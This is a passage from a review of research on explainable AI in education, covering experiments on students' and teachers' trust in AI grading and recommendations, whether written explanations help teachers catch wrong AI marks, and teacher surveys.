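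The two groups wrote about equally good abstracts, averaging 15.7 points out of 21 with explanations and 14.9 without. On a later quiz about how to write an abstract, the students with explanations averaged 90 and the others 82, a significant difference. Chen reports no quiz beforehand, so the group with explanations may have known more at the start. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effects of the suggestions and the chance to ask questions. Chen hoped that the design would build trust but did not measure trust.

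In *Explainable AI as an Interactional Resource* (2026), Tianyi Chen reports preliminary results from 72 undergraduates learning the programming language R over three half-hour sessions. One group had no AI, another had an AI that gave short answers, and a third had an AI that explained its answers step by step. For example, when a student asked why calculating an average failed, the short-answer AI supplied the corrected code. The step-by-step AI also explained that the data had missing values, that R carries these through a calculation, and how the correction dealt with them. After allowing for scores on an earlier test, the third group did better on a test of understanding than either of the others, and the group with the short-answer AI did no better than the group without AI.

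These AI explanations are closer to teaching than to what lawmakers mean by an explanation. The steps are about R, not how the AI reached its answer, so they can help a student even if they misdescribe the AI's process. The same may be true of the reasons on the writing dashboard, since a student learns from a correct comment like "your abstract doesn't state the method" whether or not it is why the LLM took off points. The two experiments are small, and neither tested students weeks later. Orgill and colleagues, who explained the grader rather than the subject, found no difference between the groups' test scores after the exercises, though the activity was short.

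### Perceived and actual fairness

Most of these experiments measured how fair a grade seemed without checking whether it was right. Kizilcec cites research in which algorithms that correct for markers' bias made peer grades 30% more accurate. The learners who saw every adjustment may therefore have lost trust in a method that was fairer than the simple average many of them expected. Individual grades could still be wrong, since in another study Kizilcec cites, 66% of peer grades were within 10% of the instructor's grade. The medium message reassured disappointed learners in general, including some who may have had good reason to complain.

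Students' suspicions of AI grading can also be partly justified. *When Do Undergraduate Students Prefer AI?* (Yildirim-Erbasli, Ilgun Dibek and colleagues, 2026) describes a psychology course where an LLM application marked four quizzes. Only 35% of the students considered its grading fair, although about three-quarters found its feedback helpful. The application gave weak answers higher marks than the instructor did, and strong answers lower marks.

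Students are also more likely to notice some grading errors than others. In a 2023 experiment summarised by Orgill and colleagues, Li and colleagues deliberately had a grader make mistakes. When it marked a wrong answer as correct, students were less likely to suspect an error, and they learned less. When it marked a correct answer as wrong, only some students were worse off, and those more engaged with the material probably coped better. An explanation might help students spot either kind of error, or might persuade them to accept the wrong mark. Testing that would require giving students deliberately wrong grades with and without explanations, and counting how many they challenged.

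## Experiments on teachers' stated trust and acceptance

Students mostly have to accept the software their school has chosen, while teachers have more say because they can ignore predictions they distrust. Researchers have therefore run separate experiments on teachers, typically showing them a system's output with and without explanations, then asking how much they trust the system and whether they would accept its advice.

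### Explanations about chemistry and explanations about data

A dashboard on PETEL, a learning platform for school science, groups classmates who got similar questions right and wrong, so that the teacher can give each group different work. It uses cluster analysis, which puts similar cases together without learning from examples of correct groups. The dashboard shows the teacher who is in each group but not why those students were grouped together.

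*Explainable AI for Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Feldman-Maggor, Nazaretsky and Alexandron, 2024) presents a way to explain the groups that cluster analysis finds among students. In one example, the analysis found four groups based on students' answers to 13 questions on stoichiometry, the arithmetic of how much of each substance a chemical reaction uses and produces. The researchers then trained a second program that predicted a student's group from her answers with 92% accuracy, and used SHAP to find which questions most influenced its predictions. The teacher gets a chart that ranks the questions by this influence.

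This explanation is data-based, meaning it describes which inputs separated the groups. The same four questions (9, 6, 8 and 5) were the most important for groups 1 and 3. But more than 70% of group 1 answered each of them correctly, while fewer than half of group 3 got questions 9, 8 and 5 right. The chart alone would give a teacher nearly the same reasons for a group that had mastered the material and one that was struggling with it. To plan a lesson, she would have to check the results, reread the questions and work out what skill they share.

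When the researchers interviewed 12 teachers, most accepted the charts in some form, but several disliked how they were presented. One wanted the graphic replaced with a sentence saying that most students in this group had answered a certain question correctly and the other groups had not.

A subject-based explanation gives the reason in terms of what the class is learning. For a stoichiometry group, it might read, "These students can balance an equation but go wrong when they convert grams to moles." A teacher can plan a lesson from that sentence and compare it with the students' notebooks.

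Feldman-Maggor and three colleagues tested subject-based and data-based explanations on 41 practising chemistry teachers in *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance*. The teachers found the subject-based explanations easier to understand. Understanding, trust and acceptance of the system's recommendations were all positively correlated, as the researchers' model had predicted.

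Each teacher judged more than one kind of explanation, so the advantage of subject-based explanations cannot come from one group of teachers being better informed than another. The evidence that understanding leads to trust, and trust to acceptance, is weaker, because the researchers could vary the explanations but not how well a teacher understood them. A teacher who already likes the platform may rate all three highly. Another may find an explanation clear because she agrees with the recommendation, just as educators in the EPFL interviews may have trusted charts that matched their beliefs. The chemistry teachers' views on how to teach also affected whether they would adopt such a system.

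Subject-based explanations are also less faithful to the cluster analysis, which uses only right and wrong answers. "They cannot convert grams to moles" is someone's interpretation of what the missed questions have in common. If the students missed those questions because the wording was confusing, the explanation would be wrong despite being clear and convincing.

Someone also has to write these explanations for every set of questions. In *Human Experts Vs. LLMs*, 16 chemistry teachers compared explanations of student groups written by ChatGPT and by human experts, without knowing which was which. They generally preferred ChatGPT's for groups with simple patterns of results and the experts' for more complex ones. The paper warns that relying on LLMs could work against students whose knowledge is more complex, the groups teachers are least able to make sense of alone. In *Improving Course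 Recommendation Systems with Explainable AI*, instructors rated LLM-written explanations more highly when the prompt included course content. This fits the chemistry result, but only three instructors took part.

### Trainee teachers with and without explanations

Random assignment gives better evidence that explanations themselves raise trust. Wang, Bian and Chen (2024), in *Using explainable AI to unravel classroom dialogue analysis*, worked with software that analyses what teachers and pupils say in lessons and might, for example, label a pupil's remark as a claim or as evidence for one. In a related paper, *Opening the Black Box*, Wang (2024) explained such a model by calculating how much each part of the text contributed to the label.

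All 59 trainee teachers in the experiment first used the software without explanations. The researchers then gave 30 of them the software's analysis with explanations, while the other 29 continued to see only its predictions. The trainees who received explanations reported significantly more trust in the software and more willingness to use it. They were also highly satisfied with the explanations, and in interviews they described how these had changed their view of the software.

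The two groups did not differ significantly in cognitive load, the mental effort the task demanded. In Davis's model, extra effort would make people less likely to accept the software. The result suggests that these explanations were not a great burden, but they may still have required some extra effort, because an experiment with groups of about 30 will miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about half the time.

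A smaller experiment had a similar result. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me Why*, built a chatbot that asks a teacher about a pupil's problem behaviour, such as aggression, and recommends what to do. The researchers did not want to rely on the LLM's own account of its reasons, so they looked for the evidence behind each recommendation by calculation. They first found the turn of the conversation that most increased the probability of the recommendation, then scored each sentence the teacher had said in that turn:

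score(s) = log P(r | s) − log P(r | U without s)

Here r is the recommendation, U is everything the teacher wrote in that turn, and P is the probability that the LLM gives to r. A sentence scores highly if it alone supports the recommendation better than the rest of the turn does. Suppose a teacher writes "He hits other children when he loses a game" and "He joined the school in March." If the recommendation is to teach the boy ways to calm down, the sentence about hitting should score higher. The chatbot then shows the top sentence, and the LLM writes an explanation based on it.

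In 78% of cases, the top sentence matched one that two education experts had marked as supporting the recommendation. This mainly tests plausibility, since the experts marked the sentences that ought to support the advice. The scoring does measure the LLM's behaviour, but nothing checks the prose the LLM writes around the chosen sentence.

Twenty-two trainee teachers used the chatbot without explanations on five cases and answered six questions about trust, for a total score from 6 to 30. Twelve of them then used a version with explanations on five more cases, while the other ten continued with the version without explanations. Median trust rose from 17 to 19 in the group with explanations and stayed at 18 in the other. The difference between the groups' gains was statistically significant, but the median of the group with explanations only moved from one point below the other group's to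 one point above it.

Both experiments changed the software halfway through for one group only. Those trainees had a new feature to react to, and may have guessed from the repeated trust questions what the researchers hoped to find. Neither experiment included a placebo explanation like the one that led pupils on Wiski to accept more recommendations. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only self-reported trust and that their results do not establish whether explanations lead to better decisions. Their chatbot also made mistakes, scoring 0.71 out of 1 in tests of identifying the type of problem behaviour, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. A general trust score cannot show whether trust rose for the good recommendations, the bad ones or both.

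### The appeal of a complex algorithm

If people trust what they understand, they should trust a simple rule more than a complicated one. According to Williamson and Kizilcec (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Transparency in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing on Trust*, the learning platforms Khan Academy and ASSISTments decided that a student had mastered a topic once she answered several questions in a row correctly. They chose this rule over Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), which researchers have studied far more. Williamson and Kizilcec wondered whether providers feared that teachers and learners would not trust an algorithm that is hard to explain.

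BKT estimates the probability that a student has learned a skill and updates it after every answer. Suppose the estimate is 50%, a student who knows the skill slips up 10% of the time, and a student who doesn't know it guesses correctly 25% of the time. After a correct answer, the probability that she knew the skill is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 78%

BKT then accounts for the chance that she learned the skill from the exercise. If that chance is 10%, the estimate rises to about 80%. If she had answered wrong, the same steps would have lowered it to about 21%.

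The researchers recruited participants online and analysed the answers of 136 of them. The participants were not teachers. They imagined preparing for a university admissions exam with an app that moves on once its algorithm decides they have learned a topic. Everyone first read about a rule called "3 Right in a Row", then about BKT. Some read a single sentence on BKT, and others also read a list of what it takes into account. Some saw a plain table of a sample student's answers, and others saw a table that also showed the estimated probability of learning in colour.

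Of the 136 participants, 105 preferred BKT, 54 of them strongly. Longer explanations did not significantly strengthen this preference, which was already clear among people who had read only one sentence. Compared with the simple rule, the explanations did make BKT seem more accurate and people more confident that the app would prepare them for the exam, especially when they saw both the list and the coloured table. Trust also rose, but not significantly (p = 0.076). People's ratings of how well they understood BKT did not change significantly.

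The explanations thus made the algorithm more impressive to people but did not make them feel they understood it better. They contained no evidence that BKT was accurate, and studies comparing it with simple rules have had mixed results. The list also mentioned question difficulty, the number of hints and the time taken to answer. Basic BKT uses none of these, so the description made it sound more thorough than it usually is.

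In 2025, Williamson and Kizilcec reported that educators also preferred algorithms described as complex. Simplicity may fail to earn trust because simple rules are easy to criticise. Anyone can see that a student might guess three answers in a row, or that one slip after two correct answers sends her back to the start, whereas most people would not notice BKT's weak points, such as a badly chosen guessing rate. A preference for BKT may therefore be a sensible reaction to a crude rule or deference to something that sounds scientific. The 2021 experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, partly because everyone read about the simple rule first and one algorithm had a much more technical name.

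A school that adopts a readable model, like Chicago's on-track rule, may therefore have to show staff how well it predicts, preferably next to a complex model tested on the same students. Otherwise teachers may choose the complex model because they cannot see its faults.

Teachers may also prefer one algorithm to another without wanting to use either. Kaufmann (2021), in *Algorithm appreciation or aversion?*, notes early findings that teachers, like other professionals, tend to be "algorithm averse", meaning reluctant to rely on a program's judgement. Consistent with this, participants in an experiment in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* trusted human teaching assistants more than models. They read reasons for concern about students that came from either two assistants or two models, and trusted the assistants more even when the reasons were identical.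 As the two accounts of a student diverged, trust in the models fell, while trust in the assistants stayed the same.

### Dashboards explained by teachers and by an LLM

Despite this preference for human sources, educators may rate an LLM's text above a teacher's when they judge the text itself. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, Deriyeva and Paassen (2025) showed 12 people with university teaching experience three versions of a dashboard for students, in random order. One displayed only estimates of a student's skills, another added explanations and advice by human teachers, and another added explanations and advice by an LLM. Each version presented two invented students.

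Participants rated their satisfaction with the explanation of the skill estimates and with the advice on what to study next. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations, where 0.8 is large by convention.

| Comparison | Advice on what to study next | Explanation of skill estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written text rated above no text | 2.40 | 0.82 |
| LLM-written text rated above no text | 3.65 | 2.20 |
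| LLM-written text rated above teacher-written text | 0.95 | 1.34 |

The differences in ratings between the dashboards with and without text are not very informative, because the plain dashboard contained no advice and was bound to score badly on how satisfactory the advice was. The comparison between the LLM and the teachers is more informative, but it doesn't show that LLMs explain better than teachers in general. Deriyeva and Paassen describe the LLM's text as more extensive and detailed and acknowledge flaws in the teachers' text. Teachers with more time, or instructions to write as much as the LLM, might have been rated as highly.

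The participants also rated the system's performance higher with the LLM's text than with the teachers' text, although the skill estimates came from the same kind of model in both versions. Their ratings of how well they understood the system hardly differed. As with BKT, the explanation improved people's opinion of a system without making them feel they understood it better. The researchers conclude that LLM explanations can enhance students' learning, but no students took part, so this is a prediction by educators.

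### Ratings and decisions

Another experiment from Bielefeld University recorded teachers' decisions as well as their opinions. In *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?*, Khalid, Deriyeva and Paaßen (2025) asked 12 university teachers to choose which of four tasks a simulated student should do next and to decide when the student had learned enough. The simulated students were camels learning to travel in space, to keep the teachers from using their own subject knowledge.

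Three models predicted the student's success on each task. Two were interpretable: Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) and performance factors analysis (PFA), which estimates skill from a student's past successes and failures. With these, the teacher also saw a graph of the student's estimated ability. The third, deep knowledge tracing (DKT), is a neural network that produces no such estimate, so the teacher saw no graph. When each model had earlier chosen the tasks by itself, the interpretable models had done far better than DKT.

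| Model | Graph of ability | Tasks until mastery, model choosing (median) | Tasks until mastery, teachers choosing (median) | Sessions that teachers ended too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | Yes | 6 | 8 | 16% |
| PFA | Yes | 6 | 7 | 5% |
| DKT | No | 14 | 7 | 3% |

The teachers rated the readable models as more usable than DKT (about 60 points out of 100, compared with about 50) and felt they understood them better. They also rated PFA's performance above DKT's. But their students learned no faster with the readable models, and slightly more slowly with BKT than with DKT, a difference that only just reached significance. The teachers made up for DKT's weakness by using other information on the screen, such as which tasks trained both skills at once. They chose the best task more often with DKT than with the graphs.

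Khalid and colleagues suggest that the teachers may have trusted the graphs too much, misread them or had too much to take in. BKT's graph tended to overestimate ability, which would explain why teachers using it stopped early more often. The students were simulated, and teachers normally know far more about their classes, so the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary teaching. It shows that teachers can rate a model as clearer and more usable without making better decisions. Testing whether explanations help teachers notice specific wrong outputs would require a different kind of experiment.

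*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports the same gap between opinion and decision in a test of software that helps plan nurses' shifts. Trust correlated strongly with how explainable people found the system (0.71), and several participants said explanations made them readier to act on its advice. Yet explanations did not significantly change how often people accepted the advice or how confident they were in their decisions. The paper suggests that people were reassured by the explanations but did not weigh them as evidence. With only the questionnaires, researchers could easily have concluded that explanations increase acceptance. The correlation among the 41 chemistry teachers is open to the same doubt.

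Even a well-run experiment of this kind measures a first impression. Participants in the BKT survey needed about ten minutes, and the trainees in the chatbot experiment saw explanations for only five cases. Few would have had time to learn where the system tends to go wrong, which a teacher needs to know to judge how much to trust it. Participants also did not have to fit the software into a working week, so their stated willingness to use it reflects the benefits more than the effort.

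The evidence also comes from few people and few research teams. *Explainability in Predictive Learning Dashboards* (2026), a review of how dashboards with explanations affect educators, covers 22 studies from 2015 to 2025. Deliang Wang worked on both experiments with trainees, who have little classroom experience to weigh against a system's advice and may be easier to persuade than experienced teachers. Feldman-Maggor and colleagues interviewed experienced teachers about the PETEL charts, and one who was undecided about them said, "I have to try it myself to trust it."

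## Experiments on whether teachers catch the system's errors

How much a teacher trusts a system does not necessarily show whether they will correct its mistakes. Two recent experiments tested whether educators catch errors by showing them some outputs that the researchers knew to be wrong. One varied the explanation that came with an AI's judgement, and the other varied whether a wrong mark seemed to come from an AI or from a colleague.

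### Judging a tutor's praise

Tutors learn to give sincere, specific praise that credits a student's effort rather than talent, so "Good job" is not enough. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether examples of praise met this standard, sometimes with help from an LLM.

The researchers collected 216 responses that tutors had given in a simulated maths lesson. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist decided which were effective, and GPT-4 agreed with them 88% of the time. The participants were 47 trained tutors, with an average age of 22, and 48 people from an online recruitment site. After a short lesson on effective praise, each participant judged 20 responses in each of five conditions: no AI, GPT-4's label alone, the label with a written reason, the label with the relevant words highlighted, and the label with both. The researchers arranged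 for the label to be wrong four times in every set of 20, three times on good praise and once on bad praise.

The table gives the share of judgements that participants got wrong. The first row gives their error rate on the same kinds of cases with no label to follow.

| What participants saw | AI wrong: tutors | AI wrong: online participants | AI right: tutors | AI right: online participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
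| No AI | 52% | 54% | 25% | 22% |
| Label only | 66% | 76% | 21% | 13% |
| Label and written reason | 75% | 80% | 16% | 12% |
| Label and highlighting | 65% | 79% | 20% | 10% |
| Label, reason and highlighting | 72% | 84% | 16% | 8% |

Tutors accepted 66% of the AI's errors when they saw only its label, and adding a written reason raised this to 75%. Reasons also made tutors less likely to reject a correct label. Both effects were statistically significant across all 95 participants. Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of mistake.

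The reasons made tutors agree with the AI more, whether its label was right or wrong. Disagreement fell by about a quarter in both cases, from 21% to 16% where the AI was right and from 34% to 25% where it was wrong. If the reasons had helped tutors tell good labels from bad ones, disagreement would have risen where the AI was wrong.

Whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right. Over 100 judgements with this AI, written reasons would stop tutors from rejecting about four correct labels but also cause them to miss about two errors they would otherwise have caught. If tutors reacted the same way to a less accurate system, reasons would do more harm than good if the system was right less than about 64% of the time. Most flags from the imaginary system that flagged Dana were wrong, so her teacher might judge better without a reason beside each one.

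Neither kind of explanation significantly improved overall accuracy. Tutors were right 70% of the time with the label alone and 73% with a written reason, while someone who accepted every label would have scored 80%. Tutors also took longer with explanations, spending 10 to 12 seconds on a response compared with about 6 seconds with the label alone.

The tutors and the online participants were about equally accurate without AI help, so the tutors had no measurable advantage at this task. The paper nonetheless describes a paradox of expertise, because the online participants did better when both groups had the help. They did better by following the AI more closely, which helps when it is right four times in five, but they also let more of its errors through. The tutors were also young and were judging a sentence or two of praise, so the results are a poor guide to how a teacher with twenty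 years' experience marks essays.

The four critical cases in each set were hard. Without AI, participants got slightly more than half of them wrong, about as many as by chance, and the experts who set the correct answers had not always agreed at first. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how an AI sways people in doubtful cases than of whether they would notice an obvious error. The researchers also made the first five labels in each condition correct so that participants would not lose confidence in the AI, which may have encouraged them to follow the later labels.

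These figures come from the September 2025 preprint. Chen and colleagues revised the paper in January 2026 and presented it that year at the Learning Analytics and Knowledge conference (LAK). The revised abstract reports the same sample and conclusions. The first author's summary, *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (Chen, 2026), repeats the preprint's main significance tests. The summary compares participants with an AI that is right 88% of the time, GPT-4's accuracy on the original collection, but the labels participants saw were right 80% of the time, so 80% is the fairer comparison.

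### How a reason can lower scrutiny

A written reason supports only one answer. Suppose a tutor writes, "You stuck with it even when your first method failed. Well done!" and the LLM rejects the message because "well done" is a stock phrase. A reader who checks the reason finds the phrase and may feel that she has checked the label. Without the written reason, she would have had to go through the guidelines herself, and would probably have noticed that the message praises persistence.

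Participants in the experiment who saw reasons worked more slowly and were no more accurate, which fits this account but does not prove it. They may have spent the extra seconds reading the AI's argument instead of rereading the praise. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, point out that it takes mental effort to judge an AI's decision and its explanation and then work both into a decision of one's own. A tired marker can avoid most of that effort by accepting an explanation that sounds right.

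Over-reliance also seems to increase when decisions are difficult and when people use an AI repeatedly. In a thesis at the University of Munich, Zelun Tony Zhang found that people were especially prone to rely too much on an AI in these situations, and that explanations based on the AI's input features did not effectively prevent this. The participants were lay people working on simple tasks, but a teacher marking her sixtieth borderline essay with AI scores is in both situations.

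Chen and colleagues cite research that is more favourable to explanations. In some of it, highlighting inside the text reduced mental effort and helped people judge whether the AI was right. In other work, people grew suspicious when an AI's visual and written explanations conflicted. An explanation seems most likely to help when checking it is much quicker than doing the task. The praise in Chen and colleagues' experiment took a few seconds to read, so an explanation could save almost no work. For a 2,000-word essay, a comment that quotes the sentence where a student lost a mark could save a teacher a long search.

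### A wrong mark from an AI or a colleague

Teachers can also defer to an AI that gives no reasons. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 working teachers in Greece a student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject. Each teacher also saw a list of which of the five answers were correct and, beside it, a deliberately wrong score of 5 out of 10. The researchers told half of the teachers that the score came from a colleague and the other half that it came from an algorithmic grading system.

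For some teachers four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the score was too harsh. For the others only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the score was too lenient. Each teacher then gave a mark of her own. The outcome, which the researchers call the "grading fairness gap", is the distance between that mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

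When the fair mark was 8, a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

| Score shown | Average gap, score from a colleague | Average gap, score from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5, fair mark 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, fair mark 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought an AI had made it. The paper reports a 22% larger gap for the AI, based on a difference of 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50) after adjusting for teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Either difference is small on one exercise, but it could decide a borderline grade.

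The label made no significant difference for lenient scores. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, but when the researchers analysed all the teachers together, the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores. The finding is narrower than automation bias, which by itself would predict more deference to the AI for both kinds of score. Teachers also corrected lenient scores less fully than harsh ones, regardless of who had supposedly given them.

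The gap is an average, so it doesn't show how individual teachers behaved. If half of them had left the 5 alone and the other half had given the fair mark, the gap would be 1.5, the same as if every teacher had moved the mark halfway to the fair one. A school would want to know which happened, because a few teachers who never change a mark need a different remedy from a whole staff who change marks too little.

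Monash University's press release *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* misdescribes the result. The teachers rated the AI well below the human grader on qualities such as ability and fairness, and their willingness to let AI grade averaged −1 on a scale from −5 to 5. They still let more of the AI's harsh marks stand than the human grader's, so a trust questionnaire would have predicted the wrong result.

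Goulas and colleagues suggest that a harsh AI seems competent, and they attribute about 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores to perceived ability. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers considered the human grader more able in both situations. The teachers answered the questions about ability after giving their marks, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Goulas and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

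Deference to harsh AI scores was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Monash University quotes Megalokonomou as saying it is concerning that the people pushing AI in schools may be the least likely to catch its errors. The evidence that the groups differ is weaker than this remark implies, because some groups' uncertainty ranges overlap, and the paper advises caution.

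The experiment varied the label on the score but not the explanation, so it cannot show whether a reason would have helped. Every teacher had the list of right and wrong answers and could work out the fair mark from it, which is better evidence than most grading software offers. Some teachers may have had good reasons to depart from that mark, for example if they thought the one wrong answer was the most important. But this would not explain the difference between the labels, which remained when the researchers moved the fair mark up or down by a point.

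Errors are harder to see in ordinary marking than in this exercise, and teachers would have many more scripts to mark. The researchers think the extra scripts might make teachers rely on the AI more or might prompt more independent judgement. The paper recommends better explainability as part of the solution, but only one of these two experiments varied explanations, and it found that written reasons increased over-reliance.

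### Trials of AI grades with and without a reason

The same researchers have designed a more direct test. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), an entry in the American Economic Association's registry of trials, describes a plan for about 1,500 school teachers to mark short pieces of student work. For each piece, the teacher would see no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or the same grade with some context about the task and a one-sentence rationale. Some of the AI grades would be wrong, so the researchers could count how often teachers accepted good advice and rejected bad advice.

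The plan includes a group with no AI grade, which the Greek experiment lacked. Without such a group, no one can tell how much of a teacher's error comes from seeing a wrong score and how much she would have made anyway. One weakness of the plan is that the rationale always comes with the extra context, so a difference between the second and third conditions could be due to either.

The registration gave an end date of January 2026. The registry lists no results, and the researchers do not appear to have published any by December 2026. In their June paper on the Greek teachers, they still leave varying the amount of explanation to future experiments. It is therefore unknown whether a one-sentence reason helps teachers catch a wrong grade.

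In a later trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) plan to have 3,000 teachers each mark one real handwritten script. A third would work without AI, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant set up to be either fair or consistently harsh. The researchers will also vary the student's name to see whether it affects the mark and whether AI support reduces that effect. The trial was due to end in July 2026 and has no posted results. It doesn't vary explanations either, but it should show whether teachers resist a harsh assistant when they mark real work without a list of the right answers.

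### Designs that might raise scrutiny

A teacher who marks a script before seeing the AI's score can compare the two marks and look again where they differ widely. In the praise experiment, on the cases the AI got wrong, tutors made mistakes 52% of the time with no label and 66% after seeing one, so committing to an answer first could prevent some of those 14 percentage points of extra error. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier research, not on grading, in which designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced over-reliance.

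Asking teachers to mark before they see the system's mark works only if they then keep the marks they got right. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Human–AI Collaboration in Education*, found that people kept moderate trust in an AI even when it disagreed with them, so some teachers may change a correct mark to match the system's. Marking first also removes most of the time saving, which is why schools buy the software. A school could limit the lost time by asking teachers to mark only a random sample of scripts first.

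Some teachers themselves want to score an essay before seeing the AI's score. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, Keulemans, Meller and colleagues (2026) showed seven university teaching assistants a prototype that uses GPT-4o to score essays on each criterion of a rubric. One objected that the order should be "the teacher first". In response, the researchers propose a version that places the AI's score beside the teacher's and lets her show or hide it. A busy marker might leave it showing, so a system meant to reduce over-reliance would have to withhold the AI's score until she has entered her own.

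Showing how uncertain the AI is could direct a teacher's attention to the scripts that need it. The Belgian prototype displays a small certainty graph beside each score, and a click opens an explanation of how the system reached the score and where human judgement matters most. Interface design specialists had preferred graphs to numbers, and Keulemans and colleagues cite research in which educators found little value in a bare confidence figure. These findings concern preferences, which Buçinca and colleagues warn do not predict how well people perform on thinking tasks. No one tested whether the graphs helped the assistants find wrong scores.

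An uncertainty display also has to be accurate. If it shows high confidence in an LLM's wrong mark, the teacher has one more reason to accept that mark. A school can check the display by running the AI on scripts that teachers have already marked and seeing whether its marks are wrong more often where the display shows less certainty.

Even accurate information about an AI's performance may not change what teachers do. The prototype includes a report on how closely the AI's scores matched human scores in previous years. Three of the seven assistants thought the AI would save time on matters of form, such as language and referencing style, and one said, "You can almost blindly accept it." They still thought so after learning that the AI agreed with people less on language than on content. Seven people are too few to generalise from, but this reaction shows that teachers' beliefs about what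 computers do well can outweigh performance figures.

The prototype also makes the teacher accept or edit each score separately, which the researchers connect to the AI Act's oversight duty. She can't approve a whole essay with one click, but she could still tick every box without reading. Four of the seven assistants worried about the workload, mainly because the short explanations added up to a lot of text. The extra text and boxes might make teachers check less carefully, but the study didn't measure the effect of either.

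Another approach is to show teachers only where to look, without recommending a decision. Knowledge at Wharton's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a chess study that compared signals drawing players' attention to a position with signals recommending a move. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a recommendation from the attention signal alone, and weaker players got less. Players also performed worse after following recommended moves, even though the recommendations were highly accurate. Grading software could likewise mark a paragraph for a second look without proposing a score, so the teacher would have no score to defer to. This might suit experienced examiners better than trainees. However, the evidence comes from chess, and teachers might still stop reading the paragraphs that the software had not marked.

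Training may help too, and Megalokonomou's team is developing a programme following its Greek experiment. She argues that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong" and that teachers need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to slip. A school could show them this by mixing scripts with deliberately wrong AI marks into a practice batch, then telling each teacher which wrong marks she had accepted. The school could also count how many errors teachers caught and missed, with and without explanations on the screen.

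## Surveys, interviews and records of use

The experiments don't show whether teachers would use the same software during a busy term. To find out, researchers either ask teachers or check the software's records of use, and the two kinds of evidence often conflict.

### What teachers say they trust

Viberg and colleagues surveyed 508 school teachers in Brazil, Israel, Japan, Norway, Sweden and the United States between November 2022 and June 2023. Teachers rated nine statements about trust from 1 to 5, such as "I fully trust using AI-based educational technology in my classroom." They rated similar sets of statements about expected benefits, such as help in spotting pupils who are off task, and about concerns, such as that algorithms do not understand pupils' emotions. The researchers also asked how knowledgeable and confident teachers felt about AI in education, and tested teachers' understanding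 by asking which descriptions came closest to what AI is. The options ranged from autonomous robots to algorithms that use large amounts of data to make decisions.

The table shows how much trust changed when a teacher scored one point higher on each measure. The middle column comes from two separate analyses, one of benefits and concerns and one of teachers' characteristics. The last column comes from a single analysis of all the measures together.

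| Measure | Change in trust, separate analyses | Change in trust, everything together |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | +0.45 | +0.39 |
| Concerns | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| Knowledge and confidence, as teachers rated them | +0.16 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Understanding of AI, as tested | +0.10 | +0.04 (not significant) |

Expected benefits and concerns accounted for 49% of the variation in trust. Adding every other measure, including country, age, subject and cultural values, raised this only to 58%. Age, gender and level of education made no significant difference. Teachers who knew more about AI seem to have trusted it more because they expected more from it and worried less. But the survey ran only once, so teachers may equally have learned about AI because they already liked it. As with the chemistry teachers, a general liking for the software could also inflate the links between the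 answers.

The differences between countries are hard to interpret. The Israeli teachers, who trusted AI most (3.71 on average), came from professional development groups and a master's programme. The American teachers, who trusted it least (2.93), all came from one school district in upstate New York.

Viberg and colleagues deliberately set aside the features of particular systems, so their results cannot show how much explanations matter. Understanding AI in general is also different from knowing why a system flagged a particular student. They still recommend guidance on how algorithms work when discussing their finding that teachers who dislike uncertainty trusted AI more. The finding gives this advice little support, because those teachers trusted AI more without any such guidance.

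*Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of AI lesson planning in low-resource schools, comes closer to the question. Its questionnaire asks teachers whether they will trust an AI tool more if they better understand how it makes decisions, and whether they will trust its insights more if it has more data. Both items ask teachers to predict their own reactions. A teacher can easily agree with the first, and her agreement shows that she finds the argument for explanation plausible, but not that an explanation would change what she does.

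### Explanation beside workload, training and accuracy

*Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries* (2026) reports that teachers saw both benefits and risks in AI, and that the balance varied widely between countries. Ler's review of recent research, *Teacher Optimism on AI Is Dropping. The Reason Isn't the Technology*, cites a spring 2026 survey in which 55% of American teachers opposed using AI in the classroom. Support had dropped by eight points since the start of the school year.

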